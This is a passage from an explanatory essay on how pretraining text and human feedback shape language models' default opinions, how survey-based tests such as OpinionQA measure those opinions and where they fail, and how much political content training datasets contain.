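# How human text and feedback shape the values of language models

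## What a model's default values are and how training could produce them

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer requests. Developers train these assistants on an enormous body of human writing and a much smaller set of example answers and ratings, which people, and more recently other models, produced specifically for training. All of this material contains opinions, and assistants also express opinions in their answers.

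*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" as an example of a value-laden prompt, meaning one that calls for a normative judgement and not only for the recall of facts. "What is the current immigration rate?" is a factual query on the same subject. People who ask an assistant the first question rarely say whose view the reply should take. When they don't, the assistant may support immigration, oppose it, or go through the considerations without taking a side. Its reply is a default judgement, the evaluative answer a model gives when nobody has told it which viewpoint to take. If a user asked it to answer as the mayor of a border town, the reply would instead be role-play, which is evidence about how the model imitates mayors.

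A model picks its words at random according to their probabilities, so it can give different answers to the same question. Its default judgement is therefore better thought of as a set of proportions than as a single answer. Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as the average probability, over many questions and many generated answers, that an answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the issue. Counting neutrality as a stance seems right, since never taking a side on an issue such as abortion is also a default.

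Bhatia and colleagues describe a model's values as latent positions that underlie its answers, and they infer these positions from the answers much as economists infer people's preferences from their choices. A weaker definition, that a model's values are regularities in its answers and choices, is enough to describe the existing evidence. This definition does not imply anything about inner experience.

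### How a text carries a norm

Text can describe what people do or think, or prescribe what they should do. A report that most visitors to a car park drop unwanted flyers on the ground is a description, and a statement that nobody should litter is a prescription. A story in which a woman drops a flyer and a stranger makes her pick it up is both, because it gives one more example of littering and one more of disapproval. No sentence in the story states the rule, but the reader infers it from the rebuke.

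In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, the social psychologists Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) made a similar distinction between descriptive norms (what most people do) and injunctive norms (what most people approve or disapprove of, backed by the promise of social sanctions). They noted that people easily confuse the two because what people approve of is often what they do.

Their experiments looked for situations where what people commonly do differs from what they approve of. In one, 139 people returned to their cars in a hospital garage and found a handbill under the windscreen wiper. When the experimenters had strewn the floor with litter, 41% threw the handbill down, compared with 11% when they had cleaned it. The gap widened to 54% against 6% when a passer-by had just dropped a handbill in front of them, drawing their attention to the floor. Disapproval of littering was widespread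 in all conditions. A truthful account of the garage would record that people often littered and that most disapproved of it, and a model trained on that account would learn both.

The wording of a question can also separate a model's moral judgements from its predictions about people. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), researchers gave models a dilemma in which an observer has to decide whether to report someone. They asked whether it is right to report, whether people do report, and what the model itself would do, addressing it as "you". A model could, without contradicting itself, answer that reporting is right and that most people keep quiet, but a survey of behaviour could check only the second answer.

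Philosophers usually trace the gap to David Hume, who observed in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how the second could follow from the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading is that no evaluative conclusion follows logically from purely factual premises, which R. M. Hare called "Hume's Law". Other interpreters read the passage more narrowly, as saying that nobody could first discover virtue and vice by reasoning alone, without feelings of approval and disapproval. On their reading, a person who already has moral concepts may well reach moral conclusions from facts about how a character trait affects those who observe it. The logical reading gives the sharper warning about language models, because any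 statistic about a body of text is a purely factual premise. If 70% of writers approve of a policy, it doesn't follow from that fact alone that the policy is right.

### The training stages and their objectives

Training begins with pretraining, which is by far the largest stage. Developers adjust the model so that it gives high probability to each token (a word or fragment of a word) of a very large collection of text. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), lightly adapted, the quantity they maximise is

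$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim C}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(w_t\mid w_{<t})\right].$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $C$ for the collection of text, and $w$ for one text from it, $T$ tokens long. The token at position $t$ is $w_t$, everything before it is $w_{<t}$, and $P_\theta(w_t\mid w_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the token that came next. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the collection. A model scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If "acceptable" follows a certain passage 70% of the time and "wrong" follows it 30% of the time, the model should give "acceptable" a probability of $p=0.7$, because that is where $0.7\log p+0.3\log(1-p)$ is largest.

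The result is a base model, which is poor at conversation. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, since lists of questions are common in its training text (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Base models therefore have default judgements only in a loose sense. Bhatia and colleagues had to append the word "Response:" to their questions to get answers from base models. Many developers now train the base model further on text prediction, a stage known as mid-training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this stage as using 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected material, weighted towards mathematics, science and code.

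In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. As Lambert points out, the formula is the same as in pretraining. The data differ, and the sum usually leaves out the tokens of the request so that the model learns to produce answers and not questions. Who writes the examples has changed over the years. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used roughly ten thousand examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million, most of them generated by other models such as GPT-4o. The new model is therefore also trained to imitate any slant in those models' answers.

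Preference training uses comparisons. A rater sees a request $x$ with two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and picks the better one. Developers commonly turn such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(d),\qquad d=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. $r(x,y)$ is the score of an answer, and $d$ is the first answer's lead over the second. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, turns that lead into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to produce scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula assumes that every answer has one underlying strength, which observed choices reflect noisily.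 This matters for values because the formula doesn't distinguish two raters who disagree about immigration on principle from one rater who sometimes clicks the wrong button.

With a reward model in hand, developers change the language model so that its answers score higher, while a penalty holds it near its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

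In this formula $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ is its distribution over all possible answers to $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, normally the instruction-tuned one. The average runs over requests and over the answers that $\pi$ itself generates. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they move apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) credits to Rafailov and colleagues:

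$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

$Z(x)$ only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. At the ideal end point, each answer's probability is therefore its probability under the starting model multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. An answer that the starting model would never give stays at zero probability whatever its reward, which is why *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source". Under the Bradley-Terry model, the final odds between any two answers equal the starting odds times the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. When the training text and the raters favor the same answer, their effects multiply, and a small $\beta$ can turn a modest preference into near-certainty. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, so it indicates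 which way training moves a model more than where the model ends up.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular shortcut intended to reach the same end point without a separate reward model. Solving the last equation for $r$ and substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula makes $Z(x)$ cancel, so developers can train the language model directly on the raters' choices.

Recent training recipes have more steps. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes how the reward can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* reports that work on reasoning and agents often skips preference training. Training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, ended with a mixture of automatically checked problems and preference scores. But no automatic check can mark an answer on immigration as correct, so these rewards can shape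 evaluative answers only as a side effect.

### What the objectives leave unmarked

None of these formulas distinguishes between describing what people do and prescribing what they should do. Pretraining sums the loss over every token with equal weight, whether the sentence is "most visitors drop their flyers" or "nobody should drop flyers." Instruction tuning uses the same sum. Preference training records which answer won but not why.

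That loss is larger than it may look, because raters do not all answer the same sort of question. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that a rater's judgement can extend the designers' own views to new cases, serve as evidence of some fact, or carry authority because the raters represent the public. Different instructions suit different roles. A rater asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" has to describe other people, while a rater asked "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" has to prescribe what the system should do. A developer could feed answers to either question to the same reward model, and the scores would have the same form.

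A model can still learn the distinction from context. Text that opens with "most people" continues differently from text that opens with "you ought to", and a model that ignored the difference would predict both worse. Pretraining therefore pushes the model to separate the two kinds of statement when the wording, genre or speaker shows which kind it is. This pressure is weaker when the writer leaves that unclear, as in the story of the woman and the flyer.

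There is some evidence that models learn how people behave better than how people think they ought to behave. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) tested how well models predict the social reactions that occur and those that people think ought to occur. Among people with close ties, the average F1 (an accuracy score from 0 to 1) was 0.69 for reactions that occur and 0.62 for those that ought to. Among people with weaker ties, the averages were 0.56 and 0.46. The paper concludes that models extract regularities of behaviour better than the expectations behind them. That may be so, but people may also disagree more about what ought to happen, which would lower any predictor's score.

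### What to expect of a default judgement

Pretraining alone should lead a model to give the most common view as its most common answer. The model's probabilities approach the frequencies in its training text, so it should express that view about as often as the text does.

Models may instead exaggerate the leanings in their training text. Software that always picks the most probable token turns a 70% lean into a 100% one, and preference training can multiply a lean, as just described. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that models over-concentrate on the dominant patterns in their training data and that later training narrows them further. Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse. By default the nurse was a woman in a heterosexual relationship, and even when the opening included "nurse and his partner", the model sometimes twisted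 the plot to make the nurse female. This suggests exaggeration, but Anthropic does not publish Claude's training text, so we can't tell whether the model exaggerated a majority pattern in that text or copied it faithfully.

The raters' view may also replace the majority view in the text, so that the majority view hardly matters by the end of training. Raters are few compared with the writers of the internet, and they may follow a company's instructions. On Coyne's extension model, raters are meant to apply the developers' judgement, and the developers are free to overrule a rater who departs from it.

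The remaining candidate is an ideal that few people live by. Raters reward answers that sound fair and cooperative, whatever they would do themselves. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested a consequence of this idea on 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a version with further training. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of several rounds, where players bluff and retaliate. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In single-round games, the further-trained models predicted better by about four to one, and their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the outcome at which no player gains by changing strategy alone. That equilibrium is an ideal of rational play and has no particular connection with fairness, so the study is stronger evidence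 that further training moves models away from how people behave than that it moves them towards any one ideal.

These expectations overlap, so only some questions can distinguish them. Suppose 60% of the relevant text supports a policy. A model that copies the text should support the policy in roughly 60% of its answers, and one that exaggerates the majority view should support it in a good deal more. If the model has instead adopted the raters' view, its level of support should match theirs and not change when the text changes. A model that has learned an ideal can be identified by questions about conduct, where it recommends what most people, quite possibly including the raters, fail to do.

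## Comparing a model's answers with opinion surveys

To find out whose views a model expresses by default, researchers often ask it opinion-poll questions and compare its answers with the public's. Polls are useful for this because their designers have already picked topics of public interest, tested the wording and recorded how thousands of people replied.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, the best-known test of this kind. Its 1,498 multiple-choice questions come from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021. Pew also records its respondents' age, income, religion, party and other traits, so the researchers could calculate how the US public answered each question and do the same for 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

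One survey question is how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The options run from A ("A great deal") to D ("Not at all"), with E for refusing to answer. The researchers end the prompt with "Answer:" and read off the probability that the model assigns to each letter as the next token. They drop the refusal option and every token that isn't a listed letter, then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. In the paper's illustration, A and B have log probabilities of −0.6 and −0.8, and C and D are both below −13. After rescaling, the probabilities are 55% for A, 45% for B and almost zero for C and D.

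One query thus yields a distribution over the answer letters, which may differ from what the model would write. Santurkar and colleagues report that the letters together received at least 30% of the probability on average, so in some models more than half of it may have gone to other continuations.

### The representativeness score

Answer options usually have an order, and a good measure should treat "a fair amount" as closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" is. Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, $W$. If each distribution is a row of sand piles, one per option, $W$ is the least work that turns one row into the other, where work means the share of sand times the number of steps it travels. The representativeness score of a model $m$ for a group $G$ is

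$$R_m^G=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W\big(D_m(q),D_G(q)\big)}{N_q-1}\right).$$

$D_m(q)$ and $D_G(q)$ are the model's and the group's answers to question $q$, $|Q|$ is the number of questions, and $N_q$ is the number of ordered options. The largest possible distance is $N_q-1$ steps, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the public divides 40/30/20/10 per cent over four options, from strong support for a policy to strong opposition, and one model's answers divide 10/20/30/40, the reverse of the public's. For ordered options, $W$ is the sum of the gaps between the running totals. The public's running totals are 40%, 70% and 90% and the model's are 10%, 30% and 60%, so $W=0.3+0.4+0.3=1$ and the score is $1-1/3=0.67$. Another model always answers "strongly support". Its running totals are all 100%, so $W=0.6+0.3+0.1=1$ and it gets the same score.

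In this example, a model that has reversed public opinion gets the same score as one that has exaggerated it, so the score alone isn't enough to tell whether training copies, exaggerates or replaces the common view. The average answer would be enough to distinguish the two models here. With the options numbered from 1 to 4, the average is 2 for the public, 3 for the reversed model and 1 for the exaggerating model.

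A model that picks at random, with a 25% chance of choosing each option, scores 0.83, which is higher than both. The range of possible scores is also narrower than it looks, because the worst possible answer to this question, always "strongly oppose", still scores 0.33.

### What the test found in 2023

The nine models in the study belong to the GPT-3 generation, so its results are dated. None of them represented the US public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any model was. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

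Base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. The answers of OpenAI's further-trained models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and well-off people. Santurkar and colleagues point out that this profile resembles the crowd workers who helped train OpenAI's InstructGPT, many of whom were young and had a college degree. The resemblance fits the idea that raters' views replace those in the training text, but the study did not vary the raters. AI21 Labs' further-trained model kept the profile of a base model. Two of the OpenAI models that the paper calls "human feedback-tuned" had, according to its own list, learned from example answers rather than ratings.

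The newest OpenAI model in the study, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. For example, its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. When the researchers reduced each political group's answers to the most popular option, the model's answers converged on those of liberals and moderates. The model therefore exaggerated the majority views of these groups rather than those of the whole public. It did not lean liberal on every topic, however, and on religion its answers were closest to those of conservatives.

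### Comparisons across countries

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the approach beyond the United States in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, a long-running study of values in many countries. They asked one model these questions. Their employer, Anthropic, had trained it with human ratings and a written list of principles.

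By default, the model's answers most resembled those of people in the USA, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, they did not resemble any country's answers. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. Translating the questions did not bring the model's answers much closer to those of the language's speakers. When asked in Russian, it still answered more like Americans and Western Europeans than like Russians.

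Durmus and colleagues blame the mostly English training text and the mostly North American raters. They were somewhat surprised to find that the amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. This is some evidence that the raters were not the main cause, at least in that model.

The two datasets use different scores. GlobalOpinionQA uses one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. This distance measures how far two distributions are from their average and ignores the order of the options. The table applies both scores to the imaginary question above, using base-2 logarithms for the Jensen-Shannon distance.

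| Model's answers (public: 40/30/20/10) | OpinionQA score | GlobalOpinionQA score |
|---|---|---|
| 10/20/30/40 (reversed) | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 100/0/0/0 (exaggerated) | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 25/25/25/25 (random) | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The second score does distinguish the reversed opinion from the exaggerated one, but it rates the reversed opinion as the better match. A low score on GlobalOpinionQA may therefore mean only that a model is too sure of a view that most people in the country share.

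### Persona prompts

A developer might accept a skewed default if the model could take on other viewpoints when asked. Santurkar and colleagues tried three ways of asking: an earlier survey question with the answer filled in ("Democrat"), a short self-description, and an instruction to answer as a member of the group. They tested 22 groups on 500 contentious questions and counted only the method that worked best on each question, which makes the models look better. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the group's. But all groups gained by about the same amount, so the groups that a model represented badly at the start were still represented worse than the others.

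Persona prompts can also exaggerate a group's views. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, the model called it unacceptable 0.8% of the time. When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, the figure rose to 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russians say so. The model seemed to rely on a stereotype of Russia, justifying its answer with traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

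Later studies found the same pattern in newer models. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their further-trained versions on 59 questions about the economy. It compared the real differences between six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants, with the differences in the models' answers. The base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size, and the further-trained versions roughly doubled them.

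Newer models do not necessarily match public opinion more closely than older ones. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six models answered eight questions as 640 fictional citizens, and their results differed from the real population's by 23 to 31 percentage points. GPT-6-sol was off by 31 points and the much older GPT-4.1-mini by 30. The models ran at temperature zero, which means they always chose the most probable word. This exaggerates majorities and may explain part of the gap.

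Predicting individuals' answers is even harder. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested three models by giving them descriptions of 100 participants in the World Values Survey and asking for each person's answers to 16 questions. The models picked the right option between 29% and 42% of the time, slightly better than chance. When the researchers asked the models to list arguments that people with each trait might make, the models gave arguments for only one side on half of the questions, whatever the traits. The researchers attributed this to preference training but could not check, because they tested no base models.

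### Knowing public opinion without sharing it

A model that answers unlike the public may still know what the public thinks. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, asked sixteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, what percentage of a population would choose each option. They expressed accuracy as a number of interviews:

$$r=\frac{V}{G}.$$

$G$ is the model's average squared error, and $V$ is the variance of a single person's answer. A poll of $n$ random people has an average squared error of $V/n$, so a model worth $r$ respondents is as accurate, on average, as a poll of $r$ people.

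On 961 older questions, the models estimated public opinion about as accurately as a poll of 6 to 23 people would. On 250 questions from polls taken after their training, they matched a poll of 7 to 49 people. Guessing equal shares for all options was as accurate as polling 4 people. On a question that divides people 60/40, a poll of 49 people typically misses by about seven points and a poll of 23 by about ten, so the best models can estimate public opinion only roughly. They are less accurate for some populations than others. On the surveys from Africa and Latin America, even the best model matched a poll of only 13 to 17 people.

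Asking several models doesn't help much, because they make the same mistakes. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Bang and colleagues suggest that all the models draw on largely the same public record.

The models behind these figures were estimating other people's opinions, so the figures don't describe the models' default judgements. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested both kinds of answer by asking models to reply in their own words as an interviewee and to estimate the percentage of the public giving each answer. They scored both tasks by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the public. In the interviews, base models were 0.25 to 0.27 away from the public and further-trained models were 0.37 to 0.46 away. When estimating percentages, the further-trained model came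 closer in two of the three pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, which took only the second task, came closest, at 0.14. So further training made the models' own answers less like the public's, but it mostly improved their estimates of the public's answers.

Part of the base models' advantage may come from spreading their answers across the options, since giving every option an equal share would have produced an error of 0.27. However, the base models also reproduced which groups had similar opinions (rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75), which random answers would not do.

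Current models can also reproduce some differences between groups and countries. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 differences between a group and its nation. The models scored 79% to 83% on the direction of the difference, with half credit for the 14% to 20% of cases in which they repeated the national figure. In 2025, *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* still found that models placed all countries close together near the middle of nearly every scale. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two other models on 40 countries and found them good at placing countries by their values but poor at tracing how those values had changed.

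A survey's date affects the comparison because public opinion changes. *ChronoCulture* (2026) asked models about public opinion without naming a year and checked which survey their predictions matched best. The newest survey was the best match more often than any other, but for every model, more than half of the items best matched an earlier survey. Someone who compares a model with the latest survey may therefore mistake an outdated majority view for the model's own bias.

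### Option order and the pull towards even answers

These comparisons assume that a model responds to what the options mean. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested this assumption on 43 models with 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They shuffled the options so that each one appeared under each letter, and measured how much more often than chance a model chose the letter A. Every model had a substantial bias of this kind. Swapping the two answers to the question about sex could make the small model GPT-2 seem to represent a mostly female or a mostly male population.

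*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) reports a similar weakness in Llama 2. Reordering the options shifted the 7-billion-parameter model's answers about ten times as much as swapping letters within words did. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the ratio was about four.

When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over all orders of the answer options, the base models' answers were split almost equally among the options on every question. The answers of models with further training varied more from question to question but mostly stayed closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4's answers were the most human-like, but they were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of 25 questions.

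The researchers found the same pattern in the polls behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, where models seemed most "aligned" with whichever groups' answers were most evenly spread. The pattern is therefore not limited to questions about sex, health insurance and children. A model has none of these, so an even split may be the most sensible answer to such questions.

This undercuts much of the 2023 findings. Among the religious, income and political groups in the Pew polls, Protestants and Catholics, people with low incomes, and moderates spread their answers most evenly across the options. Base models seemed to represent these same groups best. People over 65 and widowed people, whom all models seemed to neglect, spread their answers least evenly in their categories. The worked example shows how evenly spread answers raise a score, since the random model scored 0.83 and would have scored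 lower against a more united public. So the base models' resemblance to poorer, moderate Christians may have nothing to do with who wrote their training text.

*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that language models generally represent older people's opinions poorly. When measured by the percentages it stated rather than the probabilities it assigned to answer letters, Claude 3.5 matched four age groups almost equally well, scoring from 92.1 to 92.6 out of 100. The much smaller OLMo 2 scored 68.9 for people under 30 and 62.1 for those over 65.

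### Wording, forced choice and free text

Most of the tests also force the model to choose an answer. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz that places people on a left-right economic axis and a libertarian-authoritarian social axis. The quiz has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and no neutral option. Of 12 earlier papers that had given the quiz to language models, 10 pressed the model to pick an answer.

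When the prompt did not force a choice, three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer and the fourth gave one. The researchers read 100 invalid replies from ten models. In 95 of them the model emphasised that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it argued both sides. Forcing a choice therefore overrides the models' default response, which is to decline to take sides.

The choices also depended on small changes in wording. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 about each proposition in ten ways, such as asking for its "view" or its "thoughts", and the model contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions. An open model from the French company Mistral contradicted itself on 14. Changing the phrasing could move a model's overall position by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same compass.

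Next, Röttger and colleagues had the two models write texts such as blog posts and opinion pieces, still instructing them to take a clear stance. On about one proposition in three, a model that had mostly agreed in multiple choice mostly disagreed in free text. The reverse never happened. Most of the changes moved the models to the right on economics and towards libertarian views on social questions. But the models disagreed with most propositions in free text (79% of a hand-checked sample), so the apparent change of ideology may largely reflect which way the quiz words its propositions.

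Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, ran similar checks on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other large models. They reversed the order of the options in 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions, or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the format affects answers more than nationality does, a ranking of countries by how closely a model resembles them is hard to trust.

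They also tried to steer the models towards 15 countries. Even with a prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions, a model's answers were about twice as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. This test was probably too strict. At temperature zero a model gives nearly the same answer each time, and a single answer will usually be further from a national average than two national averages are from each other.

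Mazeika and colleagues had used forced choices to argue that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues also got a ranking of countries when they gave the model four options, none of them neutral. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so all 11 countries ranked equally. The model's default judgement is that the lives are equal, and it favours some countries only when the prompt rules out that answer. That leaning could still matter in an application that requires a ranking.

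### Links between answers

A model's answers can match the public's average on every question and still combine in ways that the public's answers don't. Suppose half of the public supports one policy, half supports another, and nobody supports both. A model that answers each question by tossing a coin matches both averages, but a quarter of the time its answers favor both policies. The usual method can't detect this mismatch because it asks the model each question separately.

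*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model reproduces the links between people's answers to different questions. The researchers took ten groups from the World Values Survey, such as Germans, women and conservatives, and had a small model, Phi-3, answer up to 193 questions as each group. They did this first with persona prompts, and separately with variants of the model that earlier researchers had trained on Reddit posts by members of each group. They then calculated which answers rise and fall together across groups, and compared the pattern with the one in the human answers.

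The two patterns had a correlation of 0.16 for persona prompts and 0.09 for the Reddit-trained variants, compared with 0.999 for two random halves of the human data. The Reddit-trained variants had matched the averages better than persona prompts did, but they did not match the links between them better. These links are between group averages, not the answers of individual people, and they are based on only ten overlapping groups. A stronger model than Phi-3 might also do much better.

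### Which conclusions survive

Defenders of survey tests answer some of these criticisms. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with shuffled options and with two other prompt formats. Scores fell slightly under shuffling, but the ranking of the models and the groups they resembled stayed largely the same. However, they drew only one random order per question, which weakens this check. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass as a rough guide, citing David Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on many different political tests. Röttger and colleagues' results partly support this, since both models they tested stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten phrasings.

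Asking a question many times and in many wordings makes the average more precise and evens out the effects of individual wordings, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the versions share, such as a habit of disagreeing. Free-text answers address the faults of multiple choice better than repeated asking does, which is why the stance measure that Bhatia and colleagues applied during training uses them. However, free-text answers have to be sorted into categories, which can introduce new errors. The sorting model that Grief-Albert and colleagues used agreed with a human expert only moderately well (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Sorting replies into "agree", "disagree" and "neither" is easier, and GPT-4 did it almost perfectly for Röttger and colleagues.

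Claims about which country or income group a model most resembles are the least reliable. They depend on small differences in score, which can also arise from the order of the options or from how evenly a group's answers are spread. The claim that several assistants from 2022 to 2024 leaned left and libertarian is better supported because it rests on many tests and phrasings, but it describes their overall leaning, not their position on every issue. Evidence about a single issue is stronger when a model takes the same stance across several wordings and in free text, as happened for some propositions in the study by Röttger and colleagues.

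The best-supported finding is that further-trained models give narrower answers than people do and turn groups into caricatures. It appeared in both the 2023 work on answer-letter probabilities and the 2026 free-text interviews. The evenly spread answers that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found are consistent with it. A model can strongly favor one answer under each order of the options and still look undecided on average, because the answer it favors changes with the order.

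Even a careful comparison with surveys can't show where a model's views came from. Pew takes steps to include people without internet access, while the writers of training text are mostly people who publish online. A model could therefore reproduce the opinions in its training text accurately and still misrepresent the public, or it could match the public because two distortions cancel out. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to measure the opinions in the training text itself.

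## How stances in pretraining text reappear in models

Most developers keep their training text secret, so researchers can compare a model's views with its training text only for a few open models. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) chose OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three base models whose pretraining texts do not overlap. For OLMo 3 they also had the data from its later training stages. In the 2026 revision, they estimated how many documents take a political side and which side, and checked whether the models take the same one.

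### Counting political documents

The researchers could not classify whole pretraining sets, which run to terabytes, so they sampled documents uniformly at random. They took 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, OLMo 3's main pretraining set, and 200,000 from most of the others. They left out the code and mathematics portions and removed non-English text.

Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" covers both balanced political writing and text with no political content, such as a recipe.

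| Training text | Documents | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3, pretraining) | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3, mid-training) | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon2, pretraining) | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia, pretraining) | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, instruction tuning | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
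| OLMo 3, preference training | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, 5.4% of the documents in the first four sets took a side, compared with 2.5% in the last two. Political text is scarcer in the later stages but more one-sided. Pretraining can also affect those stages indirectly, because developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models.

The samples are large enough that chance hardly affects these figures, but classification errors do. On 2,923 US news articles that people had labelled, the classifier missed 41% of the left-leaning articles and 25% of the right-leaning ones. On documents from the Dolma training data, it missed 19% of the left-leaning documents and 11% of the right-leaning ones. If it misses left-leaning text more often, the true ratios are higher than the table shows. Correcting for these misses alone would raise the ratio for Dolma 3 from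 1.77 to about 2.25 using the error rates from the news articles, or to about 1.9 using those from the Dolma documents.

False alarms could matter more. The classifier labelled 14% of the neutral news articles as left or right. Its error rate on recipes and product pages must be far lower, or it would have found much more political text. But it labelled about 94% of Dolma 3 as neutral, so even a 2% error rate on neutral documents would account for nearly a third of the documents it labelled political. The test on Dolma documents couldn't measure this rate because it included no neutral ones. So the finding that left-leaning text outnumbers right-leaning text is more reliable than the 5.4% figure.

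The researchers also checked the skew without the classifier's left and right labels, by counting documents from 94 popular US news sites. Left-leaning sites supplied 80% to 86% of these documents in the three pretraining sets that record web addresses. But 74 of the 94 sites (79%) counted as left-leaning, so most of this skew may reflect which news sites are popular.

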